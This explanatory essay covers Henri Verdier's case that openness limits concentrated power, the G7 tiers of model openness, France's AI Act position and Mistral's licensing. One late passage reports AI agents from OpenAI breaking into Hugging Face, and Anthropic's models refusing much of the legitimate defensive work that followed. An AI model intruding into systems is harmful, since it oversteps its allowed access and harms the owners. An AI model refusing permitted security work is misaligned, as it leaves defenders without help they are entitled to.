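# Henri Verdier and the French case for open AI models

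## Who Henri Verdier is and what makes an AI model open

Henri Verdier is a French internet entrepreneur and public official who served as France's ambassador for digital affairs from 2018 to 2025. He now directs the Inria Foundation, which is affiliated with Inria, the national research institute for digital science. He has long argued that open technology helps keep power from concentrating in a few hands. In AI, that argument bears on whether the companies that train models should let other people download them.

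Loosely speaking, an AI model is open when outsiders can copy it and run it themselves. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host. Verdier has said little on record about open AI models, and most of his case concerns monopolies, open standards and shared resources such as Wikipedia. The French government has made the case for open models more directly, and so has Mistral AI, a Paris company that publishes some of its own models. The three positions only partly overlap.

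### From start-ups to the state

Verdier came to government from business. According to his biography at Polytechnique Insights, he founded and ran Odile Jacob Multimédia, an e-learning publisher. He joined the media group Lagardère in 2007 as a director of innovation. He then co-founded MFG Labs, a data consultancy, which he left in 2012, the year before Havas Media bought it. From 2008 to January 2013 he also chaired Cap Digital, an industry cluster for digital firms.

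In 2012 Verdier and Nicolas Colin published *L'âge de la multitude* ("The Age of the Multitude"). Its publisher, Dunod, says in its presentation of the book that the digital economy belongs to the businesses and administrations that have learned to ally themselves with billions of educated, connected people. Verdier explained under oath how this works to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence, transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 2* (2026). He said Google and Facebook opened some of their assets so that outsiders would build on them, then captured part of the value the outsiders created. Google's search engine, he said, harvests links that millions of internet users wrote.

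In the book, openness is therefore a commercial strategy and a good way to become dominant. This conflicts slightly with Verdier's later position that openness mostly prevents anyone from becoming dominant. The two positions are consistent only if one distinguishes the parts a company opens from those it keeps closed.

The book ended by suggesting that the state could copy the strategy by publishing data and reusable software modules for others to build on. Verdier called this the "État plateforme", the state as a platform. He got a chance to try it in January 2013, when he took over Etalab, the office under the prime minister that opens public data to reuse. That December, Etalab launched a new version of the national portal, data.gouv.fr, which also accepted data from citizens. In September 2015 the Council of Ministers put him in charge of the state's digital directorate, Dinsic, which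 has since become Dinum.

Most of his stories from those years are about suppliers. When he arrived, officials had spent three years preparing a large contract for cloud services, and he knew that no French company would bid. He asked to add a clause requiring the state to test, before signing, whether it could move off the chosen service within fifteen days. His colleagues refused. In 2018 Google changed its charges for the Google Maps programming interface, multiplying them by 100 for some users. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2020), Verdier told deputies that he had seen sub-prefectures, the state's local offices, close websites because they could not afford 3,000 euros a year.

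He also helped launch Tchap, a messaging service for civil servants, as an example of how the state could support a free-software publisher instead of buying a finished product. By his account, Tchap now costs 11 cents per public employee per year, against 20 euros for the best commercial offer at the time. He conceded to the 2026 inquiry that this comparison was not entirely honest, since it sets a mature service against a bid about ten years old, and estimated that the commercial offer would really have cost roughly ten times as much back then. That is still a large saving, though on only one project.

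### What the ambassador did and did not decide

In November 2018 the Council of Ministers appointed Verdier ambassador for digital affairs. The post, which has no embassy, is one of the "thematic" ambassadorships that the foreign ministry uses for subjects that cut across countries, such as health or human rights. According to the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, the rank gives its holder more authority in work between ministries and easier access to some people abroad.

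Under the mission letter, Verdier was to coordinate the preparation of French positions on international digital questions and promote them. In practice he held France's seat in the bodies that govern the internet, among them ICANN, which oversees domain names. The Ambassadeur pour le numérique's *Rapport d'activité 2019* lists his 35 missions abroad in a single year and puts artificial intelligence under the first heading of his work.

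As an ambassador, Verdier could not set policy on his own. The economy ministry represented France in international talks on taxing digital companies. For European laws, such as the EU's AI Act, a secretariat for European affairs draws up the French position after consulting the ministries, and France's permanent representation in Brussels defends it. An ambassador can contribute to that position and explain it abroad.

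Verdier had to rely on persuasion. In 2020 he told deputies about a plan to sell an investment fund control of the .org domain, which many non-profit organisations use. France had no power under ICANN's statutes to stop the sale, so its diplomats asked questions and looked for allies. The sale fell through. Verdier gave a good part of the credit to California's attorney general, who had pointed out that the seller might owe twenty years of back taxes if the sale went ahead.

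In *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* (2025), the French think tank Renaissance Numérique judged the digital ambassador "very marginal" inside the foreign ministry, in both influence and resources. The ambassador's staff was equivalent to seven full-time posts in June 2025, and other directorates often paid only partial attention. For the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Verdier was envoy for global governance of AI. His main task was to run a working group on that subject, while the president's office led the overall event. His statements as ambassador are therefore good evidence of the position France was presenting abroad, but weak evidence that he had chosen it.

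His successor is Clara Chappaz, a former minister for AI and digital affairs. A decree of 10 December 2025 gave her the title of ambassador for digital affairs and artificial intelligence, according to ActuIA's *Clara Chappaz*. Renaissance Numérique had advised against adding AI to the title because it feared this would narrow the job.

Verdier now speaks more freely and in a less official capacity. At the 2026 hearing he stressed that he was not speaking for Inria. That year the Open Government Partnership also published his essay *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI*, in which he objects that "a handful of companies, investors and researchers" are driving the AI revolution. His proposed remedy is public deliberation over how AI develops, and he does not mention open models in the essay.

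### What a developer releases

"Open" can mean different things for an AI model, because its developer can publish any of the training data, training code, weights and deployment code and hold back the rest. The training data for a language model is mostly text. The training code is a program that passes this data through the model, which consists of billions of numbers, and gradually adjusts those numbers to improve the model's predictions. The finished numbers are the weights. The deployment code, a much smaller program, loads the weights and uses them to answer users' requests.

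Open-source software has a licence, though people sometimes assume it doesn't. A research note by Crédit Agricole (2025) points out that it differs from other software in the freedoms its licence grants. The four freedoms of free software are to run the program, study it, adapt it and redistribute it. MIT and Apache 2.0 are two widely used open-source licences.

Companies have used "open" for very different mixtures of these things. In May 2026, the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of large advanced economies, published a non-binding shared vocabulary in Paris. It sorts models that are free of charge into four tiers, all of which include the weights and the deployment code. The ministers named no models, so the examples here are based on what each developer has published.

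| G7 label | Licence | What else the developer publishes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open-source | Training code and all training data | OLMo 2 |
| Open Source AI | Open-source | Training code, and either the training data or a full description of whatever the developer cannot share | Apertus (borderline) |
| Open Weights AI | Open-source | Nothing further required | Mistral 7B |
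| Weights Available AI | Restricts some uses or users | Nothing further required | Llama 4 |

OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. An outsider who downloads everything can do nearly all that the institute could. They can search the training data for a particular book, or for the questions of a test on which the model scored well. They can also remove part of the data, train again and see what changes. The main limit is the cost of the large amount of computing that training requires.

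The second tier exists because developers cannot always share their data, some of which may be under copyright or contain personal information. The ministers allow an exception only where sharing is legally or technically impossible. In return, the developer must describe all the data, including where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered, and must list the data that others can obtain publicly or buy. A user can then study how the model was made and build a similar, though perhaps not identical, one. Apertus, a Swiss model from 2025, is hard to place because its makers published their training code and the scripts for rebuilding the data from public sources, and it is debatable whether that counts as publishing the data.

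Mistral AI released Mistral 7B in 2023 under the Apache 2.0 license, without the training data or the training code. A company can run the model on its own machines, train it further on its own documents and sell the result, but it cannot find out what data the model learned from or repeat the training. These limits hardly matter to most businesses, but they matter a good deal to a researcher who wants to trace a bias to its source, or to a public body that must account for a system's decisions.

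Users of models in the fourth tier have to read the terms, which the G7 ministers say can include commercial, geographical and use-case restrictions. Meta's terms for Llama 4 contain all three. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. People and firms based in the European Union do not receive the licence, so they have no right to build on the model even if they find its files online. A policy also prohibits certain uses.

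Ordinary usage is looser than these labels, so it can be unclear what a politician means by "open-source AI". An open-weight model usually means any model whose weights the public can download, including Llama 4, which falls outside the G7's "Open Weights AI". Open-source AI, in the strict sense, covers only the first two tiers. The European Commission's *Europe’s Open-Source AI Landscape* uses a wider definition, which requires code, weights and documentation to be openly available to use and modify but does not explicitly require training data. Mistral 7B could therefore count as open source under the Commission's definition but not the G7's.

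### What changes once the weights are out

Publishing weights has two consequences, and both follow from the fact that the user now holds a copy.

The first is independence from the developer. A customer of a closed model depends on the developer's prices, terms and willingness to keep serving them. Someone with the weights can run the model on hardware of their choice, keep confidential documents on site, and adapt the model to a language or trade the developer never considered. Below the top three tiers, the licence may forbid some of this, but the developer can't switch the model off remotely to enforce it. If the developer goes bankrupt or a foreign government orders it to stop serving a country, the copy still works. Verdier wanted his fifteen-day clause to provide a similar way to leave.

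Running a downloaded model still requires powerful chips, and Verdier told the 2026 inquiry that France can no longer produce its own hardware. The downloaded copy also doesn't update itself. Anyone who wants a better model has to train it further or wait for the developer to publish another, which the developer may decide not to do.

The second consequence is that release is irreversible. A developer can take the files off its website and stop offering the licence to new users, but it cannot delete the copies that other people have made and can pass on. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw a year later, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it.

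The same holds for safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. On a hosted service, the developer runs filters on computers it controls, and it can watch for abuse and close accounts. Once the weights are public, a filter operates only if the person running the model keeps it. The refusals a model learned in training are stored in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. A licence may prohibit this, and a court may punish a company that breaks the licence, but neither is much of an obstacle to someone who is anonymous or already intends to commit a crime.

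Models in all four G7 tiers are hard to recall because their weights are public. A model with fully open data is no easier to recall than one under Meta's restrictive terms, though outsiders can examine it more thoroughly. Closed models can also be misused, since their safeguards fail too and thieves can steal their weights. But as long as the weights stay private, the developer can repair a filter for all users at once or withdraw the model.

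## Verdier's argument that openness limits concentrated power

Verdier set out his views on technology and power most fully on 10 March 2026, in sworn evidence that the Assemblée nationale transcribed. The hearing covered topics from undersea cables to civil servants' messaging, but nobody discussed open AI models. Verdier made the argument about open systems himself, but mostly other people have extended it to AI models.

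### Why a French monopoly would not help

The argument starts from democracy. Verdier told the inquiry that if a people cannot choose to protect its personal data, or to keep pornography away from its children, then democracy is "an empty shell". He had made the same link years earlier in an interview with CEPA, a Washington think tank, saying that a people is sovereign only if its state is strong enough to carry out the people's decisions. He added that he was not asking for protectionism or state control of the internet.

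Sovereignty in this sense doesn't require full independence, which Verdier thinks no country has. When Donald Trump announced an extra tax on Chinese goods, Beijing threatened to raise the price of rare earths, and by Verdier's account the dispute was over in three weeks. He wants Europe to have enough leverage to bargain the same way. To show what can happen without it, he cites Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned. Guillou lost access overnight to Uber, Amazon and Netflix, and also to some French services that relied on an American company such as PayPal.

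A dominant company can put its customers in a similar position, so Verdier treats monopoly as a threat to sovereignty whatever the company's home country. "It is not enough to change the nationality of the tyrant," he said. In his view, replacing an American monopoly with a French one would improve neither democracy nor the market. He called a market with a hundred suppliers competing fairly a healthy form of sovereignty.

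Verdier came back to the phrase when a deputy asked about Palantir, an American company whose data-analysis software France's domestic intelligence service uses. He said he had always thought the contract was a mistake. Officials had assured him that Palantir could not reach the sensitive data, which was stored on machines disconnected from the network, and he was willing to believe them. He worried more that the service would come to rely on the software and be unable to respond if the company changed its prices. He hoped for European data-processing capabilities, but not for a European Palantir.

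Verdier said that open standards, free software and commons such as OpenStreetMap prevent a single actor from seizing the whole system, though they do not let Europe control it. He also sees a diplomatic use for them, because emerging economies are wary of depending on Europe too and find code they can adapt more attractive than a finished product.

Verdier listed four levers for strategic autonomy: openness, support for start-ups, national integration of an industry (as in defence) and stronger regulation. He wants Europe to use all four. National integration is the hardest to reconcile with the others, since it tends to produce the kind of dominant company he warns about. He accepts it only alongside firm rules against monopolies.

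### The Indian payment system

Verdier's main example of openness working at scale is India's payment system. As he described it, the state requires every bank to implement a free programming interface, a fixed set of commands that one program can send to another. A company with a payment app uses those commands to move money from a customer's bank to a shopkeeper's, without negotiating with each bank. By his count, more than six hundred services compete this way. Google has a large share of the market, but it owns neither the data nor the infrastructure, so it cannot disconnect anyone else.

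He said Google handled most of these payments, which appears to be wrong. PhonePe, which Walmart controls, has handled more of them than Google for years. Together, the two American-owned apps handle most of the payments. Companies still became very large under the open interface, but they could not shut out newcomers.

Rickshaw drivers in Bangalore offer a smaller example of what newcomers can do with such a system. The drivers, most of whom cannot read, questioned why they should give Uber 40% of their income. Their union commissioned its own booking app from a small local firm for about 5,000 euros. The price was low because the firm only had to build on Beckn, an open standard that already described journeys, identities and transactions.

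The designers of these systems told Verdier that the state should step in where a monopoly might capture a market, or where so many people benefit that charging for each use would be absurd, as with digital identity. It should also step in where an intermediary serves both buyers and sellers and could secretly cheat either. They leave everything else to private companies. The monopoly rule most obviously applies to AI.

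### The race to build larger models

Verdier told the inquiry that Europe was struggling to imagine its own path in AI. He said it was stuck in a race for size because it believed that one or two enormous AIs with trillions of parameters would inevitably win. He called this belief a form of ideological domination, and said that China, India and many European researchers do not think AI's future lies in such systems. He would prefer Europe to develop AI for industry, trained on factory data that is not yet public, and suggested goals such as cutting factories' use of energy and raw materials by 30%.

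This is a weaker part of his evidence. Industrial AI may well be a good choice for Europe, but China is a poor example of restraint in model size. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Its successor, Kimi K3, alarmed Silicon Valley because it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Chinese developers seem to have made large models cheaper rather than abandoned them. This helps Verdier's broader point, because Kimi K3 is open-weight, and a cheap model that anyone can download makes it less likely that only one or two companies will matter.

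### What he has said about open models

There is almost no direct record of Verdier's views on open AI models. In June 2025 he chaired a session on AI and poorer countries at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. According to the transcript, IGF's *Open Forum #82 Catalyzing Equitable AI Impact* (2025), he held back as moderator and offered only his "two cents", saying that research matters and that humankind needs "common knowledge".

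*Open Forum #37 Digital and AI Regulation in La Francophonie* (Digital Watch, 2025) records Verdier's remarks at a session for French-speaking countries. He said the internet began as a commons, with open protocols and jointly financed cables, but "gigantic industrial monopolies" were now capturing it. He compared them to the East India Company, which he said Queen Victoria could control only by abolishing it. In 2026, at the tenth anniversary of a source code archive, he described a "winter" of the commons in which enclosure and predation had become the norm. He expected it to end because society would have "no choice" but to return to cooperation (Software Heritage, 2026). None of these remarks is about whether developers should publish their models' weights.

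Verdier came closest to this argument in his 2026 essay for the Open Government Partnership, where he warns that AI could concentrate power "in the hands of those who control the models". He calls for public deliberation, whereas an advocate of open models would call for more people to have the models. He points to the Dominican Republic, where officials, civil society groups and technologists are writing a code of AI ethics together, and to Colombia, where civil society and academics are drafting a bill. He also warns that governments will find it far harder to change course once they have bought AI systems and tied themselves to suppliers.

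Open weights would help with that last problem, but not with most of the harms he lists, such as Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from people on welfare. An agency can download a free model, run it on its own machines and still use it to treat people unfairly with no right of appeal. His remedy deals with how institutions use AI, while open weights affect who can get hold of it, so someone could reasonably want either without the other.

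### How far the Indian example applies

Some of the Indian design carries over to AI models. When weights are public, many companies can host the same model, and customers can switch hosts if they dislike the prices, much as people in India can change payment apps without changing banks. The developer also cannot cut off a host that already has the weights.

The differences are large, though. Indian companies share a set of rules for exchanging messages, which Verdier stressed is cheap because it needs no great servers or data centres. A model is expensive to make. *Session 3 communautés de commons AI*, the French open-source consultancy inno3's notes on a meeting about AI commons, gives a figure of 500 million euros for an open-source language model. Indian banks must also implement the interface, whereas no developer has to publish its weights.

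Model weights also become outdated much faster than standards. A payment app that follows the Indian interface can keep working for years with minor changes, but last year's model is already well behind the newest ones. Whoever can afford to train the next model therefore keeps a good deal of influence over everyone who uses the current one.

A closer copy of the Indian approach might be a law requiring large AI services to accept the same commands and let users take their data with them. The services could keep their weights private. Users could then easily leave a supplier that raised prices, but the law would help little if a foreign government ordered all the suppliers to withdraw at once.

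Sharad Sharma, founder of the Indian think tank iSPIRT, does not expect India's success with payments to carry over automatically to AI. At the IGF session that Verdier chaired, Sharma predicted that AI would give India better teachers, doctors and medical devices, but that the models would come from abroad and foreign companies would collect the value. He wanted private innovation to build on public goods, including shared infrastructure for data sets.

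### The objection from hardware

In *Open (For Business)*, David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker (2023) made the best-known academic case against expecting openness to disperse power. They examined which parts of building an AI system can really be opened to anyone. They found a handful of very open models that outsiders can inspect, reuse and extend. But the resources needed to build a model from scratch, or to run one at scale, remained with organisations that could pay for them. They describe these resources as "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

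*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, the later version published in Nature in November 2024, concludes that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI, and that talk of openness can even make it worse. One of its examples is the free software developers use to build models. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, and each company benefits when outsiders build things that fit easily into its own systems. Verdier and Colin had described much the same strategy in 2012, with some admiration.

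Verdier and Widder disagree less than the titles suggest, because Widder and co-authors reject the idea that openness is enough, and Verdier never claimed that it was.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point in 2026 when he argued that hardware concentrates power whether or not weights are open. If two organisations have the same model, the one with a hundred times as many chips can run roughly a hundred times as many copies. It can serve more customers and run more experiments to develop its next model. This advantage probably grows as AI systems do more of the work themselves.

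Anthropic sells access to closed models, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the question. The Decoder reported that critics accuse the company of disparaging open-weight models to protect its business from cheaper competition. Still, Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, describes him as uneasy about how suddenly and accidentally power has become concentrated in the AI industry. He also rejected a blanket ban on open-weight models in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. The validity of the argument about hardware doesn't depend on his commercial interest.

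Some people who publish open models make the same point. Hakim Hacid works at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which releases its Falcon models with open weights. At a Paris symposium described in Software Heritage's *Beyond Stargate* (2026), he said that sovereign AI "is just a dream" for a country that doesn't control the infrastructure and energy needed to run a model.

The companies defending open weights in Washington also fit the objection. Axios reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Google were among dozens that signed a letter in 2026 urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft and Google rent out data centres, so all three can earn money when other people run a free model.

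### What open weights change anyway

Advocates of open models have two good replies. The first is that openness lets more organisations compete in developing models, even if control of the chips stays concentrated. Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, cited the Chinese company DeepSeek at the same symposium as proof that AI development was not only for "very rich, very closed companies". The Software Heritage account gives DeepSeek's cost as a reported 6 million dollars. That figure is misleading on its own because it covers only the final training run, not the earlier research or the purchase of the chips. But DeepSeek published its weights and methods, so other developers could start from them.

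In June 2026 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, argued that the closed laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up, and that it would "solidify monopolies", as franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported. Mensch, too, has a commercial interest. His argument is about which companies regulation would burden, which is a separate question from whether publishing weights disperses power.

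The other reply is about being cut off, and I find no good answer to it in the hardware objection.

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, Lawfare reported that October. In a question to the government published by the Assemblée nationale, a French deputy complained that tools used across Europe had stopped working overnight. The security researcher Niels Provos drew a lesson from this for open models, arguing in an essay that no political order can revoke weights a user already holds and that the user can keep exactly the same version for as long as they like, according to Noqta (2026).

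Dependence on foreign chips is also a risk, but it takes effect more slowly. If a government stops exporting chips, France will find it hard to add computing capacity or replace old machines, but the chips already in French data centres will keep running. Verdier made a related point at the hearing when he said that data centres are heavy physical infrastructure and unlikely to leave the country overnight. Open weights on local machines would therefore give a country time, perhaps several years, though its models would gradually fall behind.

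Poorer countries may benefit less from openness. On a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI*, Astha Kapoor warned that openness could end up being about adoption. Countries would spend scarce resources adopting foreign models and might become test-beds for them.

### Mozilla and the cost of upkeep

Verdier concedes that free software can be captured. His example is Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. He told the Assemblée nationale that Google had gradually cannibalised it by supplying developers and money until Mozilla depended on Google completely. He said a project survives only with active contributors, continuous investment and enough funding.

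Mozilla has become a prominent advocate of open AI in Europe. In its open letter to Emmanuel Macron, Friedrich Merz and Ursula von der Leyen, *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), Mozilla urged them to make open source a key part of their strategy and wrote that Europe "cannot buy sovereignty off a shelf". Verdier would presumably agree, but would also ask who would fund this strategy.

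As ambassador, Verdier backed a European consortium for digital commons. It took three years of negotiation with Brussels, and he expects it to receive a few million euros, about one per cent of the 500 million that inno3 cites in its notes for one open-source language model. According to the same notes, the role of open-source communities today is to prepare good data and build small language models, which leaves the large ones to companies and states.

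## How the French government backed open models, and Mistral AI's part

French officials have argued for open models far more directly than Verdier has. Five days before the Paris summit of February 2025, Anne Bouverot told deputies that France was betting on open source and its own talent in response to American and Chinese advances, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde, ouverte à la presse, sur le sommet de Paris* (2025). Here too she cited DeepSeek as proof that newcomers could compete. She expected many models to be open and thought companies would also compete on the applications they built with them, in fields such as health.

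The following month, Clara Chappaz, then minister for AI, said that AI could not be left in the hands of a few large companies and had to benefit countries with no AI companies of their own, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Clara Chappaz* (2025). She also wanted France to avoid depending too much on foreign technology.

These aims can conflict. A free Chinese model makes a country less dependent on American suppliers, and poorer countries can use it, but French officials may not want their own ministries to rely on it. Bouverot complained that DeepSeek gave slanted answers to some political questions. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, told the same meeting that open source could serve political or strategic ends, particularly in China's case. Because open weights protect users from being cut off but not from whatever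 the developer trained into the model, France wanted open models, preferably French ones.

### Softening the AI Act

The European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021 to regulate AI according to how it is used. Software that sorts job applicants, for example, would face stricter rules than software that recommends films. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks.

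France, Germany and Italy objected that November, late in the negotiations. Their joint paper proposed codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported that developers would publish data sheets about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, and that a European body would draw up guidelines. TechInformed quoted the three governments as saying that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself".

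That argument doesn't depend on openness, because lighter rules for foundation models would have helped OpenAI's closed models as much as the ones Mistral gave away.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) warned that the reversal could jeopardise the whole Act. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept stricter duties for more powerful models but weakened the rules overall. Negotiators agreed on the final Act in December 2023. It contains binding duties and fines, so France and its allies did not get their main demand. Days later Macron complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent.

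Open models did get a partial exemption. The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to do four things:

- write technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for respecting copyright
- publish a summary of the training content

Article 53 lifts the first two duties if the developer uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The two duties about training content still apply. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify.

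The exemption also ends once a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

A rough calculation suggests that Mistral's newest model, Large 4, has crossed this line. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, each of which can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. At a third of that speed, the chips together would pass 10^25 operations in about five weeks. The exemption is therefore useful mainly for small and medium-sized models, and Mistral, the French company it might have helped most, probably cannot use it for Large 4.

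### Was France protecting Mistral?

Mistral was less than seven months old when the three governments circulated their paper. Taylor Wessing wrote that the governments had acted under pressure from their domestic AI companies. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French think tank Ifri told Coffey that "France wanted to protect this French nugget" (*AI showcase pays off for France, but US tech scepticism endures*).

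Much of the suspicion concerns Cédric O. He advised the president and prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017 to March 2019, and was then minister for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. These dates come from the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), the record of his sworn evidence to the inquiry that also heard Verdier.

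The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested that O's position had shifted between the two jobs. He replied that it had not changed "one iota" and offered to send her quotations. He said the provisions he disliked had entered the text only in September 2023. His date is a few months late, given the Parliament's vote in June, but he had left government well before either date.

O objected that the Act regulates a model's power regardless of whether it studies clouds for the weather service or recommends cat videos. He said the law doesn't regulate hammers, but only forbids hitting people with them. Chatelain answered that a hammer doesn't decide where you strike. He also claimed that developers above a certain level of computing power must seek authorisation, but the Act only requires them to notify the Commission.

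The better reply to the charge of favouritism is that the rules hurt other companies more than Mistral. O said that a company with Mistral's funds could cope, but small new ones would spend their money on lawyers. Arthur Mensch had told the inquiry the day before that five of Mistral's employees, out of about a thousand, worked on compliance, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026). He called this manageable, if tiresome. But the heaviest duties apply only to models trained with an enormous amount of computing, which few very small companies have. O expects such training to become easier, which would strengthen his point.

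France's position has been consistent. In 2025, Chappaz was still saying that the law should govern uses and not the technology. The government could sincerely hold that principle and also see that it helped a French company, and O did not seem embarrassed by the second motive. He told the inquiry that without Mistral, France would have to work with the big American companies.

In February 2024, weeks after EU governments approved the Act, Mistral made its defenders' case harder to argue by announcing a partnership with Microsoft and releasing Mistral Large, then its strongest model, without publishing the weights.

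### From the AI commission to the Paris summit

In March 2024 a government-appointed commission on AI, chaired by Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, published its advice. Pouget (2024), in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, writes that its report largely dismissed the dangers of frontier models as hype and suggested that others were using those dangers to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI in the hands of companies that already dominated it.

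The commission criticized, among other measures, an American order requiring providers of computing power to report when foreigners trained powerful models on their machines. It saw the order as a way to slow foreign competitors, help economic espionage and reinforce American domination. Pouget notes that the US government had also imposed reporting requirements on its own AI companies. The commission worried more about concentrated control over AI, disruption to jobs and the erasure of languages and cultures.

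Mensch, O and Yann LeCun all sat on the commission. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models. The commission was therefore not a very independent judge of whether fears about powerful models were an excuse to protect incumbents. Pouget thought France had a good case for openness, but needed its own answer to the risks and had to convince other countries that it wasn't just protecting its own companies.

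At the Paris summit, the state and its partners launched Current AI, a public-private foundation, with an initial 400 million euros, according to Chappaz. It funds AI projects in the public interest and the tools developers need to build open models. Before the summit, the chair of the foreign affairs committee had put the plan at 2.5 billion euros over five years, so Current AI started with about a sixth of that. inno3 estimated that the initial sum would not pay for even one open-source language model, which may be why the foundation concentrates on data and tools.

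ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, also began at the summit. It is a non-profit that gives online services free, open-source software for detecting and reporting child sexual abuse material. Its purpose is not to publish rival AI models. It started with about 27 million dollars from backers including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. The French state hosted its launch but was not its main funder.

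That week, Macron announced that private investors had promised 109 billion euros for French AI infrastructure, such as buildings and chips. This was more than 250 times Current AI's initial funds.

### How France got openness into a G7 text

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and used it to win wider backing for openness. It first asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, for a paper on the economic benefits. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the paper found that open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones at launch, often at a much lower price. It also found that, across 33 countries, economic growth was higher where people contributed more to open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

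That correlation can't show which one causes the other, since a growing economy can also pay for more programmers. France had asked for a paper about the benefits of openness, and the paper left the risks to future research.

The ministers adopted their Vision on AI Openness in Paris on 29 May 2026. Staff of the Open Source Initiative (2026), a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of open source, helped draft it over three months and took part in the negotiations. The group's director called this the most direct involvement the open-source community had ever had in such a document. The document is stricter than the group's own definition of open-source AI about when a developer may withhold training data.

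The G7 ministers acknowledged that openness raises concerns about dual use, security flaws and supply chains. They then called for future work on the risks of AI "that is not fully open", such as malicious use. This wording is odd, since publishing the training data as well does not stop a criminal from using a model. In a wider declaration the same day, the ministers of the G7 (2026) recognised that malicious actors might use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but did not discuss whether public weights make this more likely.

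### What Mistral gives away and what it sells

Mensch told the inquiry that he and his co-founders had seen an oligopoly forming while they worked for large American companies, and started Mistral to counter it. He described giving models away as a way to decentralise the industry and displace established companies. This is close to the strategy in Verdier and Colin's book. Mistral charges for running models on its own machines, for the software that manages AI agents and for building applications. In May 2026 it expected a billion euros of revenue by the end of the year. About 20% of its software revenue came from public bodies, and half of that came from French ones.

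In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), Mistral promised customers control over costs, private data and a model's tone. It also said that public institutions could audit open models for flaws. By 2026 it was putting more emphasis on the danger of losing access. Mensch said it was unthinkable for Anthropic's Mythos model to scan the French army's code. The June 2026 export order gave the company its best example of lost access. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, called "business continuity" the top request from customers in regulated industries.

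Stock also argued that closed models can refuse legitimate security work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The incident supports the case for open models, but not for French ones in particular.

Mistral doesn't give everything away. The terms below come from Mistral's *Model weights* and *Modified MIT License* (2025), and from rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds*, which relays the company's list as of mid-2026.

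| Models | Public weights? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Small 4, Large 3 | Yes | Apache 2.0, so anyone may use, change and sell them |
| Large 2 | Yes | Research licence; commercial users must buy another |
| Medium 3.5 | Yes | Modified MIT; the 2025 text gives no rights to companies with monthly revenue above $20 million |
| Voxtral TTS (speech) | Yes | Non-commercial use only |
| Codestral (programming), Embed, Moderation | No | Paid access |

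Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026 and said in the announcement that it wants users to "own, customize, and control their AI". But companies that earn more than 20 million dollars a month have to negotiate with Mistral before they can use the weights of Medium 3.5, and the banks, carmakers and shipping companies among its customers earn far more than that.

None of these models would count as open-source AI under the G7's labels, because Mistral does not release its training data or training code. Isabelle Rauch, who chaired Mensch's hearing, introduced his model as "open source" seventeen days before France's G7 meeting adopted those labels.

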